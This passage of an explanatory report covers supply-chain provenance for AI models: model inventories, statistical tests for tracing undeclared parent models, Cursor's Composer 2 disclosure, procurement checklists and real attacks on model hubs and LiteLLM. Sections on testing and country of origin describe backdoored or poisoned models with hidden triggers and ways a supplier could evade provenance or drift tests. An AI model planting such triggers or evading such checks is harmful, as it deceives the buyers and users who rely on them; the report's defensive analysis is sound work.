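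A supplier doesn't have to publish its inventory. Suppliers object that an inventory helps rivals copy their methods and shows attackers which old libraries to exploit, but CISA accepts access controls that keep out unauthorised parties, as long as authorised ones can share the data and load it into their security tools. A supplier may also withhold entries, although a customer may then treat the inventory as incomplete.

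This works well for the hospital firm, which can send its inventory to three hospitals under contract. It works less well for the laboratory, because anyone can download its open-weight model and might have a legitimate reason to see the inventory. The laboratory would have to publish less than it tells its largest customers, or answer questions about particular datasets on request.

Hosted models, such as the one behind the dictation service, are harder because the firm can't hash them or tell when they change. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that a new inventory for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer, and suggests that customers fetch snapshots automatically. That would solve the volume problem, but only if the provider chose to reveal what each version contained.

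Even a nearly empty entry for a hosted model has some use. The G7 system cluster includes the outside services a product calls and the data that flows to them, so a hospital would at least learn that its doctors' dictation leaves the hospital and who receives it. The hospital could also require the provider, by contract, to keep a full inventory and give signed answers to questions about it.

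## What can be found out about a model whose origin is not declared?

An inventory can only contain what somebody has recorded, and in the audit by Jewitt and colleagues only 29.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had a declared parent model. Some of the others have no parent because their producers trained them from scratch, but their pages look the same as those of derived models whose uploaders left the parent field blank.

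*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the declared links to arrange 1.86 million of the site's models in family trees. The tree that starts at IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. Documentation tends to get thinner further down a tree, and a third of all models have no model card. Intermediaries add to the problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks 851,000 models that account for 97.6 per cent of the site's downloads, and finds that organisations which compress, fine-tune or repackage other producers' models have become much more popular. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

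Failing to declare a parent model matters most when that parent turns out to be faulty. Suppose the laboratory warns of a serious fault in its base model, and a start-up is offering the hospital firm a model for summarising notes that it says it trained from scratch. The firm could look for several kinds of evidence that the start-up's model was derived from the laboratory's.

| Evidence | Access the firm needs | What defeats it |
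|---|---|---|
| Configuration file and page labels | The start-up's files | Editing a text file |
| Weights | Both models' weights | Long retraining; training a new model on the old one's answers; reordering, if the comparison is simple |
| Answers to chosen prompts | The laboratory's model, and permission to query the start-up's | Long retraining; deliberately altered answers |
| Marks that the laboratory planted | Permission to query the start-up's model, and the laboratory's secret prompts | Fine-tuning, sometimes; filtering out the secret prompts |

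### Clues in the files

A model's configuration file lists details that software needs to load the model, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. People who adapt a model usually keep most of this file. The file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, reproduced in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), still contains the name of a Microsoft model, DialoGPT-small. A start-up that wanted to hide its model's origin could delete such a line in seconds.

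Ajibode and colleagues' own method uses only the tags on the model's page and the names of the settings in the file, not their values. Across 317,133 language models, they found that derived models tend to lose general settings, such as the one that controls randomness, and gain settings for a particular task or for compression. They trained classifiers on these patterns to fill in five missing labels: the licence, the method of derivation, the task, the model type and the training library. The classifiers were right 97.7 per cent of the time for the model type and 91.3 per cent for the task. The result for model type is less useful than it looks, because the configuration file often includes that label.

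Filling in the gaps quadrupled the number of chains in which every method of derivation has a label, from 31,795 to 131,788. The study's summary gives the expansion as 75.9 per cent, but that is the newly visible share of the final total. However, none of the five labels is the parent's name, and the method always gives an answer, so a prediction that the start-up's model is fine-tuned would be weak evidence. A predicted licence would be weaker still, because only the owner can grant permission.

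The firm could instead search for the model whose metadata most resembles that of the start-up's model, but the closest match might be a sibling rather than the parent. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, have more similar metadata, on average, than a parent and its child.

Weights are better evidence if the start-up will share them. Training begins from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated values at the same position. Fine-tuning usually changes each value only a little, and quantisation only rounds it. A merged model averages the weights of several others, usually derived from the same base, so that base is easier to recognise than the individual models.

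However, the start-up could easily defeat a simple comparison of weights. The units within a layer have no natural order, so it could swap two of them along with all their connections. The model would give the same answers, but its weights would no longer line up with the laboratory's. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REEF, a method that avoids this problem by comparing what two models compute internally for the same input. Distillation, in which a new model is trained on an older model's answers, is harder to detect from the weights because the new model has its own weights.

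### Comparing answers

If the start-up offers its model only as a hosted service, the firm can still send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the suspect model's responses. The test relies on the fact that derived models tend to continue a text in the same way as their parent models.

The tester collects T random openings of sentences and avoids predictable ones such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue with "be". Each model adds one token to each opening. The agreement rate between the suspect g and the candidate parent f is the share of openings on which they choose the same token:

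μ = (number of openings where f and g agree) / T

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester measures the suspect's agreement with several control models that are certainly not its parents. For control i, with agreement rate μᵢ, a standard z-test measures whether the difference is larger than chance would explain:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T), where p = (μ + μᵢ)/2

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal. Using several controls gives several chances of a false alarm, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For three controls and an overall limit of 5 per cent, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/3, the next no more than 0.05/2, and the largest no more than 0.05. The test reports a derivation only if all three pass.

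Here is the test applied to the start-up's model with 1,000 openings. The numbers of matches are invented.

| Compared with the start-up's model | Matches | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's base model | 460 | | | |
| Control C | 300 | 7.37 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| Control B | 380 | 3.62 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Control A | 410 | 2.26 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the test indicates that the start-up's model descends from the laboratory's. If control A had matched 430 times, its p-value would have been 0.089 and the test would not have indicated descent. With the same percentages but 4,000 openings, that p-value would have been 0.0035 and the test would have indicated descent.

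The 5 per cent threshold limits the risk of mistaking chance agreement for similarity, but not the risk of accusing an innocent start-up, because two models can be similar for other reasons. If the start-up had trained its own model on much the same medical text as the laboratory, a small excess of agreement could be real, and a larger test would be more likely to detect it.

### How often the tests are wrong

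Nikolić and colleagues measured this second risk on two collections of Hugging Face models, totalling over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters each. With 3,000 openings, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive verdicts were correct. The verdicts became less reliable as the number of openings grew, probably for the reason just given. In these trials, the test had to pick the parent from many candidates. When the tester instead named one suspected parent, as the firm would, nearly all positive verdicts were correct.

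The result depends heavily on the controls. With only four control models, chosen at random, 55 per cent of positive verdicts were correct in the collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10 per cent in the collection that included specialised medical and coding models. The firm should therefore choose other models that handle medical notes as its controls.

It should also check how it formats its questions. A base model continues raw text, whereas a chat product wraps each question in a template. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested base models against descendants that used their normal formats, and the 2025 test did no better than guessing. When every model received raw text, the test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones 98.8 per cent of the time.

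Stemma, a method for testing whether one model derives from another, takes its name from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars trace copies through inherited variants. From 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, it selects 40 that the parent model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B shared its parent's answer on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On the selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

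Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with up to 14 billion parameters. Stemma, a method for detecting related models, found 87.8 per cent of the 98 related pairs when set to flag 1 per cent of the unrelated pairs by mistake. The best older method found 19.4 per cent. But 1 per cent of the 672 unrelated pairs is only six or seven, so the real rate of false alarms could be noticeably higher or lower.

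Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate can produce many wrong matches when few of the models screened descend from the faulty base. If the firm screened 1,000 models and 20 of them were descendants, Stemma would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the flagged models would not be descendants.

A model may also have several ancestors, either because it comes from a merger or because its parent was itself fine-tuned from something else. Qiu and colleagues designed a test for this, which returns a set of likely ancestors:

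1. It gives the suspect and all the candidates the same prompts (100,000 in the main experiments) and measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's.
2. It finds the closest candidate and calculates how much closer it is than the average one, allowing for random variation.
3. For each prompt, it shuffles these distances among the candidates. It repeats the whole shuffle 1,000 times and counts how often the closest candidate stands out as much as in the real data.
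4. If this happens in no more than 5 per cent of the shuffles, it adds the closest candidate to the set, removes it from the pool and starts again from step 2. Otherwise it stops.

The experiments used 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set of models identified as ancestors included both in 96 per cent of cases. The set contained 2.1 models on average, which suggests that it included about one unrelated model for every seven cases.

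"Provable" in the title means that the set is guaranteed to contain every true ancestor with at least 95 per cent probability. The remaining 5 per cent is the risk of missing an ancestor, whereas the 5 per cent in the 2025 test is the risk of seeing similarity that isn't there. The guarantee also assumes an unlimited number of prompts. In practice the results levelled off at between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, which could be expensive with a hosted model. More prompts won't help identify a parent if retraining has erased the model's likeness to it.

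Judging all the candidates together does have an advantage. Methods that examine one pair at a time get another chance of a false alarm with each candidate. Qiu and colleagues report that REEF's recall fell to about 0.1 with 50 candidates, because it wrongly linked clean models to at least one of them. (The figure seems to be the share of clean models that REEF cleared, which is not what recall usually means.)

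Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. That is reasonable when a company is searching its own servers for descendants of a faulty model, but much less so when a start-up has lied about its model's origin, because it could retrain the model to answer Stemma's public exam questions differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions and warn against accusing anyone on the score alone.

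### Marks planted in advance

The laboratory could make its model easier to recognise by planting a mark, usually called a watermark, before release. For example, it might train the model to answer each of ten nonsense questions with a particular word drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Researchers usually reserve the word "fingerprint" for traits that a model acquires naturally.

If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of getting each answer right, its chance of getting three or more right out of ten would be about one in 8 million. The tester can calculate this without any control models, which is a big advantage in a dispute. But the laboratory has to prove that it chose the questions beforehand, because otherwise it could have searched for questions on which the two models happen to agree. It could prove this by entering a salted hash of the question list in a transparency log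 before releasing the model.

Planting a mark takes extra training and may make the model slightly worse. Nikolić and colleagues note that many marks do not survive ordinary fine-tuning well. A mark also can't help with models already public without one. Once the laboratory reveals the questions to prove its case, anyone can train the answers away.

### What Cursor disclosed about Composer 2

Cursor, a widely used coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The launch materials presented Composer 2 as Cursor's own model and did not name an outside base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) credits Moonshot's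 staff with the discovery.

Cursor admitted it almost at once. Lee Robinson, an employee, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time.

The criticism concerned disclosure rather than permission. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

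Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gave a fuller account. Cursor had chosen Kimi K2.5 after testing possible base models on coding knowledge and other measures. It then trained the model further on a "large code-dominated data mix" and rewarded it for good solutions in simulated coding sessions. The Decoder reports that, before the admission, Sanger had told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code. That was at best true of the training Cursor did itself, but a customer who didn't know about the base model had no reason to doubt it.

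As promised, Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in its launch announcement for Composer 2.5. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) had already announced an inquiry in April into the companies' use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the committees' November report, in which Anysphere says it "plans to explore phasing out" such models.

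It is hard to say whether an output test would have caught this. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the largest model Zhang and colleagues tested. The other two studies covered even smaller models and fairly light changes, whereas Cursor used about three times as much computing for its own training as went into the base model. The published error rates may not hold for a case like this.

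### Has a hosted model changed?

The firm may never learn which model its dictation service uses, but it can find out whether the service has started to behave differently.

The firm could have actors record 200 dictations and send them to the service twice on the first day. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two transcripts are identical for 188 of the recordings. The other 12 show how much the output varies when nothing has changed. A week later the firm sends the recordings again, and only 170 transcripts match the first set. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.0017.

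This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firm runs the test every week. With a limit of 5 per cent each time, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the service never changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5 per cent, it needs a limit of 0.05/52, or roughly 0.001, and this p-value is slightly above that. The firm should repeat the test with more recordings before it complains. With 400 recordings and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.00002.

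Such a result shows that the service has changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model or only changed its instructions or settings. If the provider claims to run a particular open-weight language model, the customer can download that model and use Stemma to compare it with the service. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 91 set-ups that differed in their instructions, settings and access to outside documents. Stemma recognised 93.5 per cent of related pairs, again with false alarms on 1 per cent of unrelated ones.

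However, Stemma is designed to recognise a model's relatives. If the provider switched to a compressed copy of the same model to save money, Stemma would probably still report a match, and the customer would have to compare new answers with its own saved ones to notice the difference. Stemma also needs the original model's numerical scores for each answer option, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. Zhang and colleagues mention newer methods for auditing hosted models, including one that tests how consistently a model answers questions near the limits of its knowledge.

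A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test recordings and send only those to the old model. The firm can make this harder by sending them at irregular times among real dictations and by regularly replacing some of them.

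## What should an organisation check before it uses an outside model or dataset?

The hospital firm can avoid much of this investigation if it checks each model and dataset before using it. The eight-country guidance of March 2026, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends most of the checks the firm needs, but groups them by part of the supply chain. The table puts them in the order the firm would carry them out for the laboratory's base model. It also draws on CoSAI's advice that engineers pin software to exact versions and verify saved models again before each use. The costs are rough estimates for a small firm.

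| Step | In the hospital case | What it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the supplier | Confirm that the account on the hub is the laboratory's | Lookalike names, anonymous copies | An hour for each new supplier |
| 2. Pin an exact version | Request one revision, never "the latest" | Changes that nobody at the firm approved | Minutes, plus a regular review |
| 3. Fetch into quarantine | Download to an isolated machine | Harmful files reaching patient records | A spare or rented machine |
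| 4. Verify the signature or hash | Run the checking program | Altered, missing or mixed-up files | Seconds or minutes of computing |
| 5. Insist on a safe file format | Refuse weights that can run code | Code that starts when the model loads | Nothing, or an hour to convert the files |
| 6. Scan | Check the files and their software | Known malware and vulnerable libraries | Minutes, plus time spent on false alarms |
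| 7. Test behaviour | Draft letters from notes with known answers | Poor quality, some poisoning | Days of a pharmacist's time |
| 8. Record the component | Add it to the inventory | Not knowing later which products contain it | Minutes |
| 9. Admit it to a registry | Approve this version for this purpose | Engineers using untested copies | A day or two of delay |
| 10. Check again before loading | Compare the files with the registry's hash | A swap in the firm's own storage | About a minute for a very large model |
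| 11. Keep a route for withdrawal | Be able to block the model and warn the hospitals | Faults that emerge later | Storage and an annual rehearsal |

Pinning a model to one version matters because a producer can replace the files behind a model's name at any time. If the firm's program downloads the latest version, the firm may test one set of weights in March and run another in June. But a pinned model doesn't receive fixes until somebody approves the new version, so the firm needs a date for reviewing each pinned model.

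The guidance recommends quarantining outside datasets, but quarantine makes at least as much sense for models. The isolated machine used for this should have no access to patient records or company passwords, and no internet connection once the download is complete.

### File formats and scanners

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of those instructions can run any command on the machine. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a header giving the name, size and position of each block of weights, so it has nothing for the computer to execute. The eight agencies also accept formats that describe a fixed sequence of calculations, and loading programs that can be set to read only the weights. They write that these methods "rarely have significant downsides", so this step probably gives the most protection for the least inconvenience of any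 in the procedure.

If the laboratory offers only a pickle file, the firm can convert it to a safe format on the quarantined machine. It should verify the laboratory's signature before converting the file and sign the converted copy itself. The safe format covers only the weights. Some models also come with their own scripts for installation or for preparing text, and the firm should read those scripts or refuse them.

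Scanners are less dependable. The agencies report that malicious model files still get past the checks on popular sharing sites, and that the effectiveness of scanning tools "can be hard to verify". They also describe malware hidden in a model's weights, which ordinary antivirus software may not scan. Pruning, compressing or fine-tuning the model can break up such code, though this often makes the model perform somewhat worse.

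CoSAI also suggests watching what the software does. The firm could have the model draft a few hundred letters in quarantine and record which files and network addresses the program tries to reach. Turning notes into letters does not require contacting an outside computer, so any attempt to do so would be a strong warning sign, even if every scan had passed. The firm can later use the same record as a baseline for the live system.

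### Testing the model and the letters

Behaviour tests take the most work because somebody has to decide what the right answers are. Suppose the drug with the false dose appears in one letter in 300. If the firm tests its fine-tuned model on 300 notes picked at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the drug. A test with one note for every drug the hospitals prescribe would always include it, and a program could compare the dose in each letter with the dose in the note.

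The test notes must not come from the vendor. If the firm set aside some of the vendor's letters for testing, the expected answers would also contain the false dose, and the poisoned model would get full marks. The agencies added a warning about this in March 2026.

A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only when, say, a particular phrase appears in the notes. Ordinary tests cannot rule this out because the firm would have to guess the phrase.

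The letters are easier to check than the model. A script could compare every dose with the maximum in a standard drug reference and flag most tenfold overdoses within minutes, though it would miss a change from 5 milligrams to 6. The agencies also suggest training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers. The firm's fine-tuning run took 53 minutes, so it could easily do two more, each on half the letters. The two models would probably give different doses for the drug if all the false doses were in one half, but the same wrong dose if the vendor's employee had altered letters in both.

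### Approval and withdrawal

The registry can be a spreadsheet, but it gives more protection if the firm's servers check it automatically and block any model whose hash is not listed. Each approval should state a purpose, because a model that passed tests for drafting letters may be unfit to suggest treatments.

To withdraw a model, the firm marks its hash as blocked. A server that has already loaded the model will keep running it until somebody restarts the server, and the copies at the three hospitals are even harder to reach. The firm therefore needs a list of which version each hospital runs and whom to call there. It should also plan what the hospitals will do in the meantime. The previous version of the tool won't help if the firm trained it on the same letters, so the doctors may have to write their letters themselves for a week.

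### What the guidance added, and what it leaves open

Australia published the first version alone, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025). It already recommended safe file formats, checksums, signatures and security terms in contracts. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined the revision of March 2026, which added:

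- quarantine and automated tests for outside data
- a registry of approved model versions
- an AI bill of materials, which organisations should both require and maintain
- a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain
- a requirement that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them

The official list of changes, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), highlights quarantine, performance testing and risk management but doesn't mention the registry. The registry may be the most useful addition, because a server can't detect an unapproved or withdrawn model without one.

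The revision is vaguer in other places. The first version reported that around 25 per cent of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but the second says only "several organisations". The first also described scanners for malware hidden in weights as "proven effective" against some methods. The second drops that claim and tells users to assess the tools themselves, which is probably sounder advice.

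The guidance is for organisations ranging from companies that train their own models to those that buy a finished service, and each is expected to set priorities from its own risk assessment. One of its questions is "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?", but it gives no standard for judging the answer. Nor does it specify how many tests are enough, who should approve a model or how quickly a firm should be able to withdraw one. A supplier could therefore claim to follow the guidance after doing very little, so a customer would learn more by asking to see the registry entry for the model it is buying.

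### Small firms and regulated ones

A firm with two engineers needs only an afternoon to pin the version, verify the files, insist on a safe format and write the hash in a spreadsheet. These steps stop most tampering after publication. The firm could leave scanning to a hub or a cloud company, as long as it recognises that it is trusting their scanners. It has to run the behaviour test itself, because only the firm and its customers know what a correct discharge letter looks like. The easiest way to reduce the work is to use fewer models, since each one needs its own tests and reviews.

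A regulated firm must be able to prove afterwards that it made the checks. It should keep the test results, have someone other than the developer approve each model, and repeat the tests for every new version. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has similar requirements in its contract clause on large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, a contractor must document how it vetted its subcontractors, collect attestations from them and report any material violation within 72 hours. If the hospital firm sold its tool to a federal hospital under this clause, an undocumented check would do little to help it comply.

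### When the buyer sees only an interface

The firm can't hash, scan or pin the model behind its dictation service. It can still test the service's behaviour, but for most of the other steps it relies on the provider's promises in the contract. The guidance suggests terms such as limits on training with the customer's data, audit rights and continuity requirements. The table matches such terms to the checks they replace.

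| Check that the buyer can't make | Term that partly replaces it |
|---|---|
| Pin an exact version | The provider keeps a named version running until an agreed date and gives notice before any change |
| Inspect the files and the training record | Audit rights, or a report from an independent auditor |
| Keep data on its own machines | A fixed storage region and a ban on training with the customer's data |
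| Block a faulty model | Prompt notice of incidents, and a right to suspend the service |
| Fall back on an older copy | A continuity plan, and help with moving to another provider |

The GSA's clause shows what terms a powerful buyer can get. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its answers less accurate. The government may suspend the model at any time. But seven days is a long time for a hospital. A service that began to transcribe doses wrongly could produce a week of faulty notes before the notice arrived, and the provider would first have to detect the problem and judge it material. The hospital firm should ask for notice before any change of model and keep running its own weekly test.

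An organisation may not get what it asks for. The GSA's clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, but a small customer usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. If those terms don't meet its needs, its realistic choices are to use another provider, keep sensitive work off the service, or run an open-weight model itself.

### Country of origin

The base model in the hospital case comes from a laboratory in another country. The eight-country guidance tells organisations to consider who owns a supplier and whether their data may go abroad, but it has no rule about where a model was made. American politicians increasingly want such a rule, mainly because of China.

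On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers bought for years before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that a model could be harder to remove than a radio because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

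*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. None of these recommendations binds a private company. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

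Much of the report has little to do with whether a particular buyer would be safe. It accuses Chinese developers of copying American models and describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks, but a hospital would not prevent either by refusing to use DeepSeek. Two of its other points do matter to a buyer. Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and their supply may become less certain because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

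The rules already in force are narrower than the chairmen's proposals and have changed quickly. The GSA's first draft, from March 2026, banned contractors from using any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains. This would have excluded Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, report that industry strongly criticised the draft, partly because the ban extended to open-source data and research. A revised draft in June replaced the ban with controls on jurisdiction, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) say contractors would have had to impose on the entire supply chain.

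The final clause still has requirements on origin and foreign control, but contractors need not pass them down the supply chain for a "fully open" model, whose weights, code and training data are all public. The exception does not cover models with only public weights. The laboratory's base model would not qualify, because the laboratory declined to name its datasets. The distinction is sensible because outsiders can examine a fully open model's history, so they have less need to rely on its producer's nationality.

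A rule based on lists of companies can change even faster. In July 2026 the Department of Defense instructed contracting officers, in its *Class Deviation* (2026), not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company merely because it was on the department's own list of such companies. The memo did not affect the weights of Alibaba's popular Qwen models.

The main argument against judging a model by its origin is that a buyer can run an open-weight model locally and test it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. The weights stay the same until Airbnb changes them, and Alibaba receives no data unless the surrounding software sends it. An American hosted service, however, might receive everything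 a user dictates and change its model overnight. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, whom Will quotes, told the GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

This argument is strong on privacy but weaker on backdoors. Tests can't prove that a model has no hidden trigger, and a coding model could write a subtle flaw into a program without any network connection. So a buyer has some reason to consider whether a producer's government might want such a trigger and could force the producer to plant one. But a criminal could also poison an American model through its training data, so domestic models need testing too. For the hospital firm, a distrusted origin would justify more testing and tighter limits on what the tool can access. A ban makes more sense for a system that controls a power grid, where a single missed trigger could do enormous harm.

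A rule about origin also works only if the firm can find out where a model came from. A company that refused Chinese models in March 2026 could have bought Cursor's Composer 2 at its launch without learning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Chinese models may also draw on American ones. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that Alibaba improved Qwen by training on the output of American models. A single "country" field in the registry would not capture either case. The firm should record separately who trained the base model, who adapted it, who owns each of those companies and where the servers are, because a customer's rule might concern any of them.

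## Which supply-chain attacks does provenance stop, and which does it miss?

Some of the firm's checks take days, so it helps to know which would have stopped real attacks. The table applies the checks to five incidents. The second was a demonstration by security researchers, who removed their malicious models afterwards.

| Incident | Check that would have stopped it | Check that would have failed |
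|---|---|---|
| Two malicious models pass a hub's scanner, January 2025 | Accept only models signed by producers on an approved list | Accept any valid signature, because the uploader could have signed too |
| Researchers take over abandoned publisher names, 2025 | Pin an exact version, or verify the original producer's signature | Rely on the name, or on a cloud company's "verified" mark |
| A repository imitates OpenAI's, May 2026 | Confirm that the account belongs to OpenAI | Rely on popularity, or on a hash from the same page |
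| Attackers publish false versions of LiteLLM with a stolen token, March 2026 | Require a signed record from LiteLLM's own build system | Compare the download with the registry's hash |
| LiteLLM's own build system publishes a false version, October 2026 | None for certain; comparing the source code's address with the expected one might have worked | Verify LiteLLM's signature |

### Files that a scanner passed

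On 20 January 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two models with hidden code that would let a stranger control the computer of anyone who loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. Both were pickle files with a fault partway through, and the scanner gave an error when it met such a fault, without reporting the dangerous commands before it. Software that loads a pickle file runs each command as it reads it, so the hidden code would have run before the software reached the fault.

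Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner. That September, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) described another malicious file, which Trail of Bits had uploaded as a test and the hub's scanners had missed. When loaded, the file could download a different model and use it in place of the original. A firm could therefore verify the file's hash and still run a model it had not checked.

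The two models from January didn't imitate a known producer, and ReversingLabs thinks somebody was testing the technique. A firm that accepted models only from listed producers would have refused them. Banning pickle files would have stopped them just as well, without a list.

### Names that changed hands

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by publisher name and model name. If the publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher name and upload a different model under it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, demonstrated this for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found models that Google's Vertex AI service still listed as verified although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those publishers' names, uploaded a model with hidden code, and gained access to the computing environment where Vertex AI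 ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

Users may get some warning if a publisher deletes its account, because their downloads fail until somebody registers the name again. They get no such warning if the publisher first moves its models to a new account, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's model.

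Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names were available in this way. Google now searches its catalogue daily for models without a publisher, but this doesn't protect programs that download directly from the hub.

If an attacker took over a hub account, pinning a model to an exact revision would protect its users. Their download would fail, or return the original files if the attacker had uploaded those too. Checking for the original producer's signature would also expose the change, provided the signature identified the producer by something more lasting than the hub account. If a hub signed models on its users' behalf, as in Kaggle's prototype, and named only the account, the new owner could obtain valid signatures in the old owner's name.

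### An impostor at the top of the list

In May 2026 the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run an extra script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers.

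The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that seemed auto-generated. The number of victims is therefore unknown and could be far below 244,000.

A hash would have been little use here. The script fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing any file in the repository. Someone who had recorded the repository's hashes on Monday could have verified them on Tuesday and still received new malware. (The attacker had also given the function that fetched the malware a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.)

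A signature would have exposed the impostor only if OpenAI signed the genuine model and users knew to expect a signature. Otherwise, the lack of one would have given them little reason to suspect the copy. The simplest protection was to follow the link to the hub from OpenAI's own website instead of searching the hub for the model's name.

### A stolen publishing token

LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application use many companies' language models through one interface. It had over 480 million downloads when attackers compromised it in March 2026, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. They reached LiteLLM through Trivy because the build system installed the scanner's newest version on every run without checking it.

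Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give two further causes. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The corrupted scanner could therefore read passwords it did not need. On 24 March the attackers used a stolen token to upload two false versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Their malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

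LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attackers uploaded the files directly, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. If LiteLLM had been publishing signed build records, the false versions would have lacked one, and users who required one would have rejected them. PyPI's hash did not protect users because it matched whatever the attackers had uploaded. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image used pinned versions.

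LiteLLM could have protected itself with the same precaution. If it had pinned Trivy to a version released before the attack, its build system would not have fetched the corrupted one.

### A valid signature on malware

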